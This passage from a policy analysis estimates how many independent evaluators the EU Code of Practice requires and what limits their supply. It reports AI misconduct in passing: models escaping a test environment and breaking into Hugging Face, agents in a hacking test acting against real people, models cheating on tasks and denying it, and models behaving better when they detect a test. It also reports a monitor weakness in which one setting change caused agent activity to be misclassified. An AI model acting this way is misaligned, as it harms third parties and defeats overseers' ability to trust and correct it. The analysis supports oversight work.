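| METR | US | Nonprofit; donations | Loss of control | Assessment of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, agreed in 2026 |
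| Apollo Research | UK | Research organisation; also offers a monitoring product, Watcher | Loss of control | Six people inside OpenAI for four months, announced in 2026 |
| Transluce | US | Nonprofit; no fee from OpenAI for its pilot | Loss of control; manipulation in part | Six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, 2026 |
| Goodfire | US | Company; venture capital, including from Anthropic | Loss of control, through analysis of model internals | Monitoring and debugging of OpenAI's training runs, agreed in 2026 |
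| SecureBio | US | Nonprofit; mainly grants | Biological part of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | Tests of GPT-5's biological abilities, 2025 |
| FAR.AI | US | Nonprofit; mainly grants | Safeguards against biological misuse | Attempts to break GPT-5's safeguards, 2025 |
| Irregular | Israel and US | Company; venture capital | Cyber offence | Tests of GPT-5's hacking abilities, 2025 |
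| UK AI Security Institute | UK | Part of a government department; public money | Biological and chemical; cyber offence; loss of control; research on manipulation | Tests of GPT-5's abilities and safeguards, 2025 |
| US CAISI | US | Part of a government agency; public money | Biological and chemical; cyber offence | Tests of GPT-5's abilities and safeguards, 2025 |

The comparison would be more useful with headcounts, since a group with 10 specialists and one with 100 each get a single row. For a sense of scale, Apollo committed six people to one risk at one developer, OpenAI, for about four months.

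Five of the nine organisations cover loss of control, more than any other risk. They include all four in OpenAI's pilot, which concentrates on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Four organisations cover biological risk, although FAR.AI's work on GPT-5 was about safeguards and did not measure the model's knowledge. Three cover cyber offence, but developers can hire only one of them, Irregular.

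The chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear category is less well covered than the figure of four suggests. The two government institutes tested GPT-5 for both chemical and biological risk, but none of the private organisations in the table specialises in chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic has worked on nuclear risk with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American warhead stockpile, but a European signatory such as Mistral AI cannot expect the same help.

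Of the four risks, harmful manipulation is the one evaluators cover least, and none of the nine organisations specialises in it. Transluce studies manipulation, but its pilot at OpenAI concerns how a model behaves towards the people it works with, while the Code's risk concerns large populations and people who make high-stakes decisions. The UK institute's work is closer to that risk. Its researchers worked with several universities on a study of political persuasion, published in *Science* in December 2025, in which almost 77,000 people in Britain talked to chatbots. The evidence requires studies on that scale, and few evaluators could repeat one in the weeks before a release.

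The shortage may exist partly because developers invite too few outside researchers to test their models. Psychologists and political scientists who measure persuasion have the domain knowledge, and those who have tested chatbots on the market can cite that as experience with model evaluations. They would mainly need secure working arrangements and access from a developer. Few people have worked with developers on persuasion, though. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) mentions one researcher who consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks, contributed to its report on GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation of the same model.

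Firms outside these nine could also qualify. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 credits the consultancy Deloitte and the laboratory company Signature Science, alongside SecureBio, with helping to develop virology tasks for Anthropic's own tests. Such firms employ scientists who understand the risk, and they have some experience with AI models. Helping a developer build an internal test is different from testing its model independently, but it puts them closer to qualifying than a laboratory that has never worked with AI.

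### A government institute

The two government institutes should meet the Code's definition of independence. Each belongs to a state, which is a legal person, and neither relies on a developer for money or management. Like every other outside tester, both need a developer's cooperation to see a model before release. If that counted as dependence, no outside tester could meet the definition.

Governments do have other interests in these companies. They buy the companies' products and hope for their investment, and in 2025 the British government signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. An institute might feel pressure to avoid embarrassing a partner. But the definition concerns whether the evaluator depends on the provider, and a government that is one of many customers does not obviously depend on its supplier.

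Availability is a bigger difficulty. Appendix 3.5 refers to signatories *appointing* evaluators, but a government institute chooses which models and risks to work on. If it declines a signatory's request, the signatory has to find a private evaluator. Without the two institutes, the number of organisations in the table falls from four to two for biological risk, from three to one for cyber offence, and from five to four for loss of control. None of the remaining organisations has a record on manipulation of whole populations.

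A company should presumably get credit for a test that an institute does carry out, provided it meets the rest of Appendix 3, because the Code does not exclude public bodies. The UK AISI describes guidance, agreed between government institutes, on how third-party evaluators should define a test's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks and draw out a model's full abilities. An institute that writes such guidance would have little trouble showing technical skill.

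### An evaluator that takes the provider's money

Payment alone does not disqualify an evaluator under the Code. If it did, only charities and governments could qualify. The AI Evaluator Forum takes a similar position. It objects to payments that depend on the findings and asks for funding arrangements that protect evaluators from losing income after an unwelcome report.

Financial dependence is a matter of degree, and the Code sets no numerical threshold for it. A company that earns 5 per cent of its revenue from one developer can survive losing the contract, but one that earns 60 per cent probably cannot, even if its contract promises complete freedom. The Code's drafters estimate that only 5 to 15 providers will need such tests, so a firm that does nothing else will find it hard to spread its income widely. A strict limit on income from any one client might therefore exclude some of the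 new commercial evaluators that supporters of a firm duty hope to attract, and the scoring criteria for financial independence will matter a great deal to these evaluators.

Transluce's arrangement with OpenAI is an example of milder support. OpenAI pays no fee, but it covers computing costs and provides devices, infrastructure and a workspace. Computing power for the tests is unlikely to count against an evaluator, because Appendix 3.4 requires the provider to supply it. Working on the developer's devices may make it easier for a small group to qualify, because the group does not have to build its own secure systems to hold the developer's most sensitive material.

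OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part. The Code allows for some screening, since outside evaluators' access is subject to background checks on people who could reach unreleased model parameters. Transluce says that OpenAI can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are acceptable grounds. A developer that used its approval to keep out a critic would be interfering with the evaluator's operations and weakening its claim to independence.

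OpenAI can request redactions before Transluce publishes its report, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. These terms limit what the public learns, but Transluce keeps editorial control and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The Code's definition covers control over an evaluator's conclusions and recommendations, so Transluce should pass, even though some critics would want more freedom to publish.

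### An evaluator that sells the provider software

A company that tests a developer's model and sells the same developer a monitoring tool has two reasons to keep that developer happy. It may also gain from alarming results, since a worried developer has more reason to buy monitoring. These incentives could bias the evaluator's judgement in either direction.

Apollo Research tests OpenAI's models and has a product in this field, Watcher. OpenAI is not known to be a Watcher customer, but if it became one, the two available standards could lead to different conclusions about Apollo's independence. The AI Evaluator Forum says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, so a large software contract would be a breach. Under the Code, the contract would be a problem only if it made Apollo dependent on OpenAI or gave OpenAI control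 over its conclusions. Apollo could keep a small contract, with separate teams for sales and testing, and still have a reasonable case that it is independent.

Goodfire is a more difficult case because its software is part of the assessment. It will use its own platform at OpenAI, and its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing such an offer shows some independence, but Goodfire's owners now know what OpenAI might pay for the company.

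Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether it has any control over the company. The Code's definition would apply directly if Goodfire tested an Anthropic model. A small minority investment might fall short of financial dependence, but a careful signatory would choose another evaluator. When Goodfire tests OpenAI's models, one of its investors is an OpenAI competitor, and the Code leaves that situation to conflict-of-interest policies.

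Goodfire's work may also not count as a model evaluation. Debugging a training run can make a model safer, but the Code calls for outside tests that inform a decision about whether a systemic risk is acceptable. If the work has to serve that purpose, four organisations cover loss of control rather than five.

### Conflicts that belong to individuals

An independent organisation can have a staff member who is not independent. Bak-Coleman cites METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, when one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The standard checklist covered only simultaneous employment, so METR could accurately answer no. Bak-Coleman found the talks in METR's published disclosures. The Code's definition would not settle the matter either, although a suitable conflict-of-interest policy would normally remove that person from the work.

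Rules against conflicts of interest would reduce the number of evaluators available at any one time. The European Commission has asked whether embedded evaluators need cooling-off periods, which keep people away from a company for some time before or after they work for it, and whether individual evaluators should rotate. An organisation with 50 specialists could rotate them fairly easily. One that can spare only six people for a developer might have to withdraw them just as they had learned how the developer's systems work, and would then need six more to replace them.

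## How much outside testing the rules call for

The Code of Practice sets no annual number of outside tests, so any figure for demand is an estimate. It depends mainly on how many new models need testing and how long each test takes. On moderate assumptions, about a dozen specialist teams working all year could do the testing the Code requires before release. Roughly twice as many would be needed if several providers released models at once, or if each risk called for two evaluators. Some developers have also promised to let outsiders work inside their companies for long periods, which could occupy nearly as many people again.

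### Providers and their models

The number of providers looking for evaluators may be near the bottom of the drafters' range of 5 to 15, because Meta and the large Chinese developers have not signed the Code.

The number of models above the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations could grow much faster, as the drafters warned. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) used data from the research group Epoch AI to estimate that about 30 publicly available models were above the threshold in April 2025. They forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165.

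To make the forecast, they projected the total computing power that AI will use, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 40 per cent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the following two years. They then divided that share between larger and smaller models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The forecast assumes those proportions will hold. It also relies on a database that omits less prominent models, so the median is more likely to be too low than too high.

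These totals are cumulative, whereas outside testing is mostly for new models. Growth from 30 models to 165 by the end of 2028 means about 37 new ones a year on average, fewer at first and more later. Some will not need testing under EU rules, because their developers do not offer them in Europe or because they only generate images or video and may not count as general-purpose models. But more testing could be needed if companies that modify someone else's model face the same duties as its original developer.

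Kumar and Manning also counted only the models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 such models a year until 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. This count is closer to what the drafters intended, since they wanted the strictest duties to apply only to the most advanced models. The Commission's choice of threshold could therefore change demand for evaluators by a factor of two or more.

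The leading developers release several models a year. OpenAI's models in 2026 included GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR assessed in June, and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's included Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. A busy developer could plausibly release three new models a year that need outside testing, but a smaller one would probably release fewer.

### When a model is exempt

Appendix 2 of the safety chapter, in the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, sets out how a signatory decides that a model is similarly safe or safer, and therefore exempt from outside testing:

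1. **Choose a safe reference model.** This is a model that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or one that has passed the full risk assessment and whose report the AI Office has received. The signatory must know enough about the model's design and behaviour, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.
2. **Compare the ways in which harm could occur.** The signatory must not foresee any materially different risk scenario for the new model.
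3. **Compare benchmark scores.** The new model must score no higher than the reference model on simple tests of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk. The signatory may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
4. **Look for other differences.** No known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards may be likely to raise the risk materially.
5. **Allow for uncertainty and explain the result.** The signatory applies a wide enough safety margin, for example to cover measurement errors, and justifies its conclusion in its report to the AI Office.

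The signatory makes this comparison separately for each risk. A new model that is much better at hacking but no more persuasive than its predecessor might need an outside test for cyber offence and none for harmful manipulation.

The exemption should cover most smaller and cheaper versions of a provider's leading model. If a provider released six models above the threshold in a year and three were cheaper versions of the others, the exemption could halve the number that needed outside testing. It should cover far fewer new leading models, since the usual reason to release one is that it scores higher than the last.

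It also does little for providers that are behind their competitors. The Code assumes that a signatory knows enough about its own models, and about any other model for which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. A smaller developer will rarely have that information about a rival's closed model. It may therefore need outside tests whenever it makes a material improvement to its own model, even if customers have had access to more capable models for months.

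The wording seems to prevent a provider from avoiding testing by releasing a series of small improvements. An exempt model has skipped part of the full assessment, so it should not serve as the reference for the next model. To be exempt, each version would have to match the last fully assessed model.

Exempt models can also create sudden demand for testing. If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because evidence emerges that its risks are unacceptable, the signatory has six months to find another reference or complete the assessments it skipped. Several models could depend on the same reference and need testing at the same time.

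### A worked example

Suppose that 10 providers each release three non-exempt models a year, and that each model needs outside testing for the Code's four specified risks. With one evaluator per risk, that makes 120 engagements a year. Thirty models a year is about twice Kumar and Manning's median for models near the frontier, but somewhat fewer than the average implied by their forecast for the 10^25 threshold.

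Appendix 3.4 gives evaluators time to design or adapt their tests, correct errors, run the tests and analyse the results. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. A team that works 220 days a year could therefore complete 11 engagements back to back, and 120 engagements would need about 11 teams. If each team had six people, the size of Apollo Research's group at OpenAI, the 11 teams would need 66 specialists.

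Eleven teams would be enough only if any team could test for any risk. Each risk accounts for 30 engagements, slightly too many for two specialist teams, so each risk needs three, or 12 teams in total. Some of the nine organisations known to work with unreleased models could probably field more than one team, so that total is nearly within reach. The mix of specialisms is a bigger problem, because the example needs three teams for harmful manipulation and none of the nine organisations specialises in it.

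The assumption of 11 engagements a year is probably optimistic. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine assessments dated 2025, three of them done without the developer's involvement. Some covered more than one model. But METR is an established organisation that concentrates on one of the four risks, and a single new team is unlikely to do better. Developers sometimes give evaluators fewer than 20 business days, which allows more engagements a year but makes the tests less thorough.

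The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row. It rounds up the number of teams and doesn't account for differences in expertise.

| Assumption | Engagements a year | Teams needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 providers, three non-exempt models each, four risks | 120 | 11 |
| 5 providers | 60 | 6 |
| 15 providers | 180 | 17 |
| 10 of the 30 models need testing for only one risk | 90 | 9 |
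| Five models need testing in the same four weeks | 120 | 20 |
| Half the engagements need 20 more days to build tests | 120 | 17 |
| Two evaluators for each risk | 240 | 22 |
| Two evaluators, and half the engagements need 20 more days | 240 | 33 |

If the releases in the example were spread evenly over the year, they would keep the 11 teams busy. But if five models needed testing in the same four weeks, the 20 engagements would each need a separate team. Those 20 teams would be idle for almost half the rest of the year unless they had other work. Bunching is realistic because competitors often respond to one another's releases, and a single company may release two strong models close together. For instance, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only weeks before METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026.

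**New tests.** A team can reuse a good test for several models, but better models eventually make it obsolete. When METR (2026) ran its existing software tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol, the measurement depended heavily on how METR handled the results. An evaluator in that position has to repair the test or build a new one. The Code's 20 days are a minimum, and the time allowed should reflect how novel the method is, so extra time for building tests is consistent with the Code. Evaluators could do some of this work between releases, but that would take time away from other engagements.

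One evaluator per risk is probably enough to comply with the Code. It refers to evaluators in the plural, but a signatory has to justify the absence of outside testing only if no independent external evaluator took part. A careful provider might still want two per risk, particularly for loss of control, where methods are least settled. Using two for every risk would double the number of engagements.

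The example also leaves out some work that the Code may require. A fifth systemic risk for every model would add 30 engagements. Signatories must repeat the full assessment when a model changes materially, and update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the six-monthly update if the model's abilities and tendencies have not changed or if a more capable model is due within a month, and they can reuse earlier results that still hold. A provider that replaces its leading model every four months would therefore need few additional tests, while one that improves the same model for a year might need four more engagements.

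Signatories also carry out lighter evaluations during development, at intervals they choose in advance. These do not have to follow the rules on outside testing, so they do not add to the number of outside tests required.

### Access after release

Measure 3.5 of the Code creates a second source of demand by giving outside evaluators free access to models already on the market, including the models' written reasoning where available.

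Each signatory must give access to an adequate number of evaluators, but the Code does not define that number. If two groups studied each of the 30 models in the example, there would be 60 projects a year, half the number of pre-release engagements. Signatories don't have to commission or pay for these projects, so the actual number will depend on how many groups apply and can fund their own work.

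These projects will probably put less pressure on the scarcest specialists. Measure 3.5 requires evaluators to be independent, but it leaves each signatory to publish suitable criteria for choosing them and does not repeat the qualifications required for testing before release. A university group without experience of unreleased models could take part and build a record that helps it qualify for pre-release testing later. Evaluators can also start when they have staff available, because no product launch depends on their results.

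Competition for evaluators is still likely when a model raises serious concerns. The experts best able to test an unusually capable hacking model after its release are often the ones other developers want to test their next model. These experts may also prefer post-release testing, because a signatory generally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### The promises of embedded evaluation

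The Code's requirements mostly concern models that a company has released or is about to release. In embedded evaluation, outside evaluators also scrutinize the company's internal models, systems, staff and documents.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators want this access. Tests of the finished model can miss loss-of-control risks because some arise while a company uses the model internally, long before release, and many depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

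The first attempts were small. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe two:

- In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The evaluator found that changing a single setting could cause an agent's activity to be misclassified, making monitoring much less likely.
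- In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. They spent six days on site and could not question the model involved. There was so much material that they had to delegate substantial analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised similar access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. In an open letter published on 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum and more than 100 signatories asked all frontier companies to embed several organisations across a range of risks.

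Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company also named four areas and seven principles for outside assessments, including time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. Assessors who want to check the fixes would have to remain available after their main tests.

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with four organisations fall short of Altman's promise, but they already require a significant number of people. Apollo Research alone has committed 24 person-months to one risk at one company. In its four months there, the team could have completed about four of the 20-day engagements in the worked example. Transluce plans to follow its six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

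### The White House Accord and other audits

Some frontier developers also face an American deadline. On 29 September 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before those standards exist.

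The effect on the EU's supply of evaluators depends on whom the companies hire. An accounting firm could check whether a safety team exists and follows its procedures, which would take few people away from testing models. An auditor who had to judge whether the safeguards work would need much the same expertise as an evaluator under the Code. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four November agreements as part of meeting its commitments under the Accord, which suggests that auditing and evaluation may overlap.

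Charnock and colleagues note that an Illinois law requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the state's AI safety rules. These audits could add to the demand for the same technical specialists if they examine more than documents.

### Why embedded work takes more people

An evaluator who tests a model before release can often work remotely, with access to the finished version and tests prepared for earlier models. The work ends when the results have been analysed and reported. An embedded evaluator has to understand the company as well as the model. METR described the flaw it found at Anthropic as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure, and that knowledge is of limited use at another developer.

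Developers also keep retraining models, connecting them to new tools and giving them new permissions, so a monitoring system that worked in March may have gaps in June. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They want evaluators to cover internal monitoring, security controls on AI agents, and alignment throughout training and use. Evaluators would also test whether the company's fixes work and investigate serious incidents.

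Security adds to the workload because evaluators may need vetting, company devices and supervised workspaces. Developers may also want a cooling-off period before an embedded evaluator can join a competitor. If developers applied similar restrictions to evaluators' next assignments, a specialist who had finished an evaluation at OpenAI might be unable to work on one at Anthropic or Google for months.

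Continuous work could require nearly as many people as all the tests before release. If each of the 10 providers in the worked example hosted one six-person team year-round, that would take 10 teams, compared with 11 for the 120 pre-release engagements. A separate team for each of the three areas that Charnock and colleagues recommend would raise the total to 30. These figures are illustrative, and smaller providers might manage with fewer people. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangements may have little value if evaluators have too few resources.

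Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation organisations may have to move staff away from pre-release tests and research, but they expect growing demand to increase capacity over time. Fewer engagements may also be needed if embedded teams that already know a model carry out its loss-of-control test before release. Doing this for every model in the example would reduce the remaining demand from 120 engagements to 90. Tests for biological weapons, cyber offence and manipulation would still need other specialists.

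The Code does not currently require embedded evaluation, but it does require model evaluations to be at least state of the art, so the AI Office could come to expect embedded work for some risks. The European Commission's questions for the AI Office's January 2027 workshop include whether assessments should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term. The choice greatly affects staffing. A six-person team that spent two weeks at a provider every quarter would use 40 working days a year there, so two such teams could cover all 10 providers in the example. Continuous assessment would need 10 teams.

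## What keeps the number of evaluators small

The Code of Practice already obliges developers to give evaluators time, computing power and access to their models, so enforcing it could ease shortages of all three fairly quickly. The Code does nothing to train specialists or fund the organisations that employ them, and the shortage of specialists looks the hardest to end. Evaluators also have to spend more on security, and they have to keep replacing their methods because models increasingly recognise tests.

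### Time and access

Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) that some testers now get days with an unreleased model where they used to get weeks. Several groups often share one connection that caps the number of requests, so they hit the limit before they can finish a thorough test. Axios relied on testers' accounts and did not measure how common these limits are, but published examples are consistent with those accounts. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

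Short testing windows increase the number of people needed. Six people working for the Code's 20 business days put in 120 person-days. Doing the same work in five days would take 24 people, and extra people would not speed up some steps, such as finding out why a test failed and rerunning it. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or adapt old ones, and often find only obvious vulnerabilities.

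Giving evaluators more time also creates problems for developers. Their own staff have to supervise the outsiders, the release may slip, and the model may change so much in 20 days that the evaluators test a different version from the one customers get. Some developers may have nobody who has set up secure outside access before. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms, which would shorten negotiations, and one employee to coordinate each evaluation.

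Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers get short windows and limited connections because developers grant access voluntarily and testers have to stay on their good side. If Chan is right, a legal duty to grant access should help more than money. The examples above all predate 2 August 2026, when the AI Office began enforcement, so they do not show whether the Code's 20-day standard works in practice.

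The Code is less precise about access than about time, and calls only for "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. For a minor update, evaluators might only send the model questions and read its answers. For a large jump in ability, they would also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. For the most consequential releases, they would be able to inspect and modify the model's internal states. Until the AI Office adopts a scale like this, a developer can argue that the lowest level is appropriate.

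### Computing power and test materials

Axios also reported that tests of hacking ability are becoming prohibitively expensive to build because larger tests use more computing power. Chris Canal, chief executive of the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran the test, and each flaw would stop being useful for testing once its details became public.

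The computing for one investigation can cost about as much as a year's salary for one of METR's senior specialists. METR used about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI donated to investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, according to *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a critical post on a security blog.

The Code requires the provider to supply computing power for outside tests, so a new evaluator should not need a large budget to run them. It is less clear who pays for materials such as unpublished flaws, which an evaluator may need before a developer hires it. Grants could cover this cost, or several evaluators could buy the materials together. Funding would ease this constraint more directly than any of the others on supply.

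### Information security

An evaluator with access to unreleased models is an attractive target for hackers. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, an attacker stole a key to publicly available models from a researcher's personal server and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. METR did not notice at first, partly because its own evaluations generate so much traffic. In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed its systems and tried to trick its staff. METR shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated, and cut off its own researchers' access to sensitive data.

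METR found no evidence that the attackers had reached sensitive information, although it had accidentally left some output from private models exposed. It has since hired a security lead, decided to recruit a full-time security engineer and bought more help from outside consultants. An organisation of METR's size can absorb those costs. A group of ten evaluators that hired two security specialists would have a sixth of its staff working on security, and it would need to hire them before it could earn anything from confidential work.

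The tests can also do damage. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), several of its teams then worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to restrict the agents' internet access, monitor tests as they run and redesign the evaluations. The institute resumed most of its testing at the end of September. Only three of the nine organisations known to test unreleased models cover cyber offence, so the pause affected a noticeable share of the supply.

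Charnock and colleagues note that transcripts of biological tests may contain dangerous details about particular pathogens, and that a malicious evaluator could misuse a model version that never refuses requests. They suggest that developers could restrict the most hazardous reports to evaluators with strong security. That is sensible, but it would exclude some university groups with the right scientific knowledge.

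The Code leaves evaluators to pay for their own security. Developers can cover part of the cost by lending devices or by keeping the model on their own servers while evaluators work on it remotely. A legal duty to use outside evaluators would not reduce the cost and might increase it, because more organisations would hold material worth stealing.

### Methods that go out of date

Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing passages about being in a test raised the share of cases in which o3 took covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. An evaluator who can only send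 questions and read answers cannot run this check.

More recent findings suggest that the problem is growing. On 2 December 2026 the UK institute published results from its tests of unreleased models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

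A model's answers can also depend on who seems to be asking. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing the apparent asker. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employee. Older models sometimes mentioned this in their reasoning, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to detect. Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, said the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

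Because models cheat, a team that once needed only a set of tasks and a way to score them now needs a reliable cheating detector as well. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models UK AISI tested on hacking tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. To detect the cheating, UK AISI had to build a monitor, revise it several times and check it against cases its staff had identified by hand. It still treats the results as a minimum estimate of cheating. In one test, which UK AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems.

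Older tests also stop distinguishing between models. Axios found that many frontier models now score highly on routine cyber tests, and Cisco built its own because existing ones could no longer measure its security models. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, said that when every model scores 95 per cent, companies may be training on the test.

All this shortens the useful life of an evaluator's experience. Someone who spent three years writing question sets may have little practice in analysing a model's internal states, which Apollo Research now considers necessary for loss-of-control tests. Apollo specialises in such tests and would benefit from the access it requests, but the o3 experiment supports its narrower claim that a model's behaviour in a test can be misleading. The Code helps a little because its access rules include internal states where appropriate, but it also requires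 state-of-the-art evaluations, so evaluators must meet a higher standard as models improve. Money can pay for research into better methods, but nobody can say how soon it will succeed.

### Staff

Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR in 2022, says a shortage of people is the main limit on its growth. She told Business Insider that METR could raise the money to expand its team many times over but could not find enough talent, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview. METR then had 35 staff and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. A few weeks later it offered between $402,048 and $578,583 for a cyberforensics specialist, according to Ottenheimer.

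METR's salaries suggest how much evaluation organisations have to pay to compete with AI developers for the same researchers. People also leave these organisations for developers, and one METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company. Still, METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, mentions strong interest from candidates and new researchers from leading doctoral programmes. Perhaps many able people apply but few can lead a difficult evaluation without years of further experience.

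The worked example of demand under the Code, with 10 providers and 12 specialist teams of six, would require 72 people, about twice METR's whole staff in August. Paying them $400,000 each would cost about $29 million a year, a modest sum for an industry that can spend hundreds of millions on training a single model. But higher pay enlarges the pool only when it attracts people from other fields, such as security testing or virology, or new researchers who still need training.

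Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that training auditors may take longer than many people realise. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the relevant skills, told her that very few people can answer the technical and internal governance questions an auditor would face. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, called continuous auditing very demanding but thought a concerted effort could overcome the difficulty.

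New laws will draw on the same evaluators. A bill in Massachusetts would require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months and annual compliance audits. Voluntary arrangements are already taking staff. Six METR employees, about a sixth of its August headcount, were due to start embedded work in October.

The number of people each audit needs is also disputed. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team must include every role on the development team, because auditors cannot check work that none of them understands. At a large developer, that would take far more than six people. But Chiodo was describing audits of whole companies, and testing one model for one risk requires a narrower range of skills.

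A legal duty to use outside evaluators would probably take years to have its full effect on recruitment, and until then it would increase competition for those already qualified. Sara Jacobs, a US congresswoman who is drafting a bill on independent auditors, told Irwin that the bill would phase the system in and have the government do some of the work until there are enough auditors. The Code has no such transition, only its exception for signatories that search for qualified evaluators and fail to find them.

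### Funding

METR has succeeded in attracting donors, and several of the best-known evaluators rely on donations or grants, but a new organisation without a reputation may struggle to attract donors. If it charges developers instead, it has to avoid becoming dependent on them.

Independence rules block some other sources of income. Security firms in other markets often help fund their testing by selling software or consultancy to the same clients. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would prevent an embedded evaluator from doing this on any significant scale, and they also rule out ownership by a frontier company.

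Donations also raise doubts about evaluators' independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced links between AI companies, charities and the Forum's 12 member organisations. He found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, Page Hedley worked at OpenAI and the charity Longview Philanthropy before co-founding Guidelight, a Forum member. Bak-Coleman asks whether the public would trust a safety inspector of BP or Shell whose funding came from oil fortunes.

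These links do not show that donors have changed any evaluator's findings, and Bak-Coleman says his concern is partly about public perception. The Code's definition of independence probably does not cover most donors, but if the AI Office treated donors' indirect influence as disqualifying, it could rule out some of the most experienced evaluators.

The Code does not specify where an evaluator's income should come from. All providers could pay into a common fund, with someone else choosing the evaluator for each model, or evaluators could work under public contracts. Either would mean that evaluators did not rely on fees from a few large clients, and that no single developer could withdraw their income after an unwelcome report.

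### How far the existing supply could stretch

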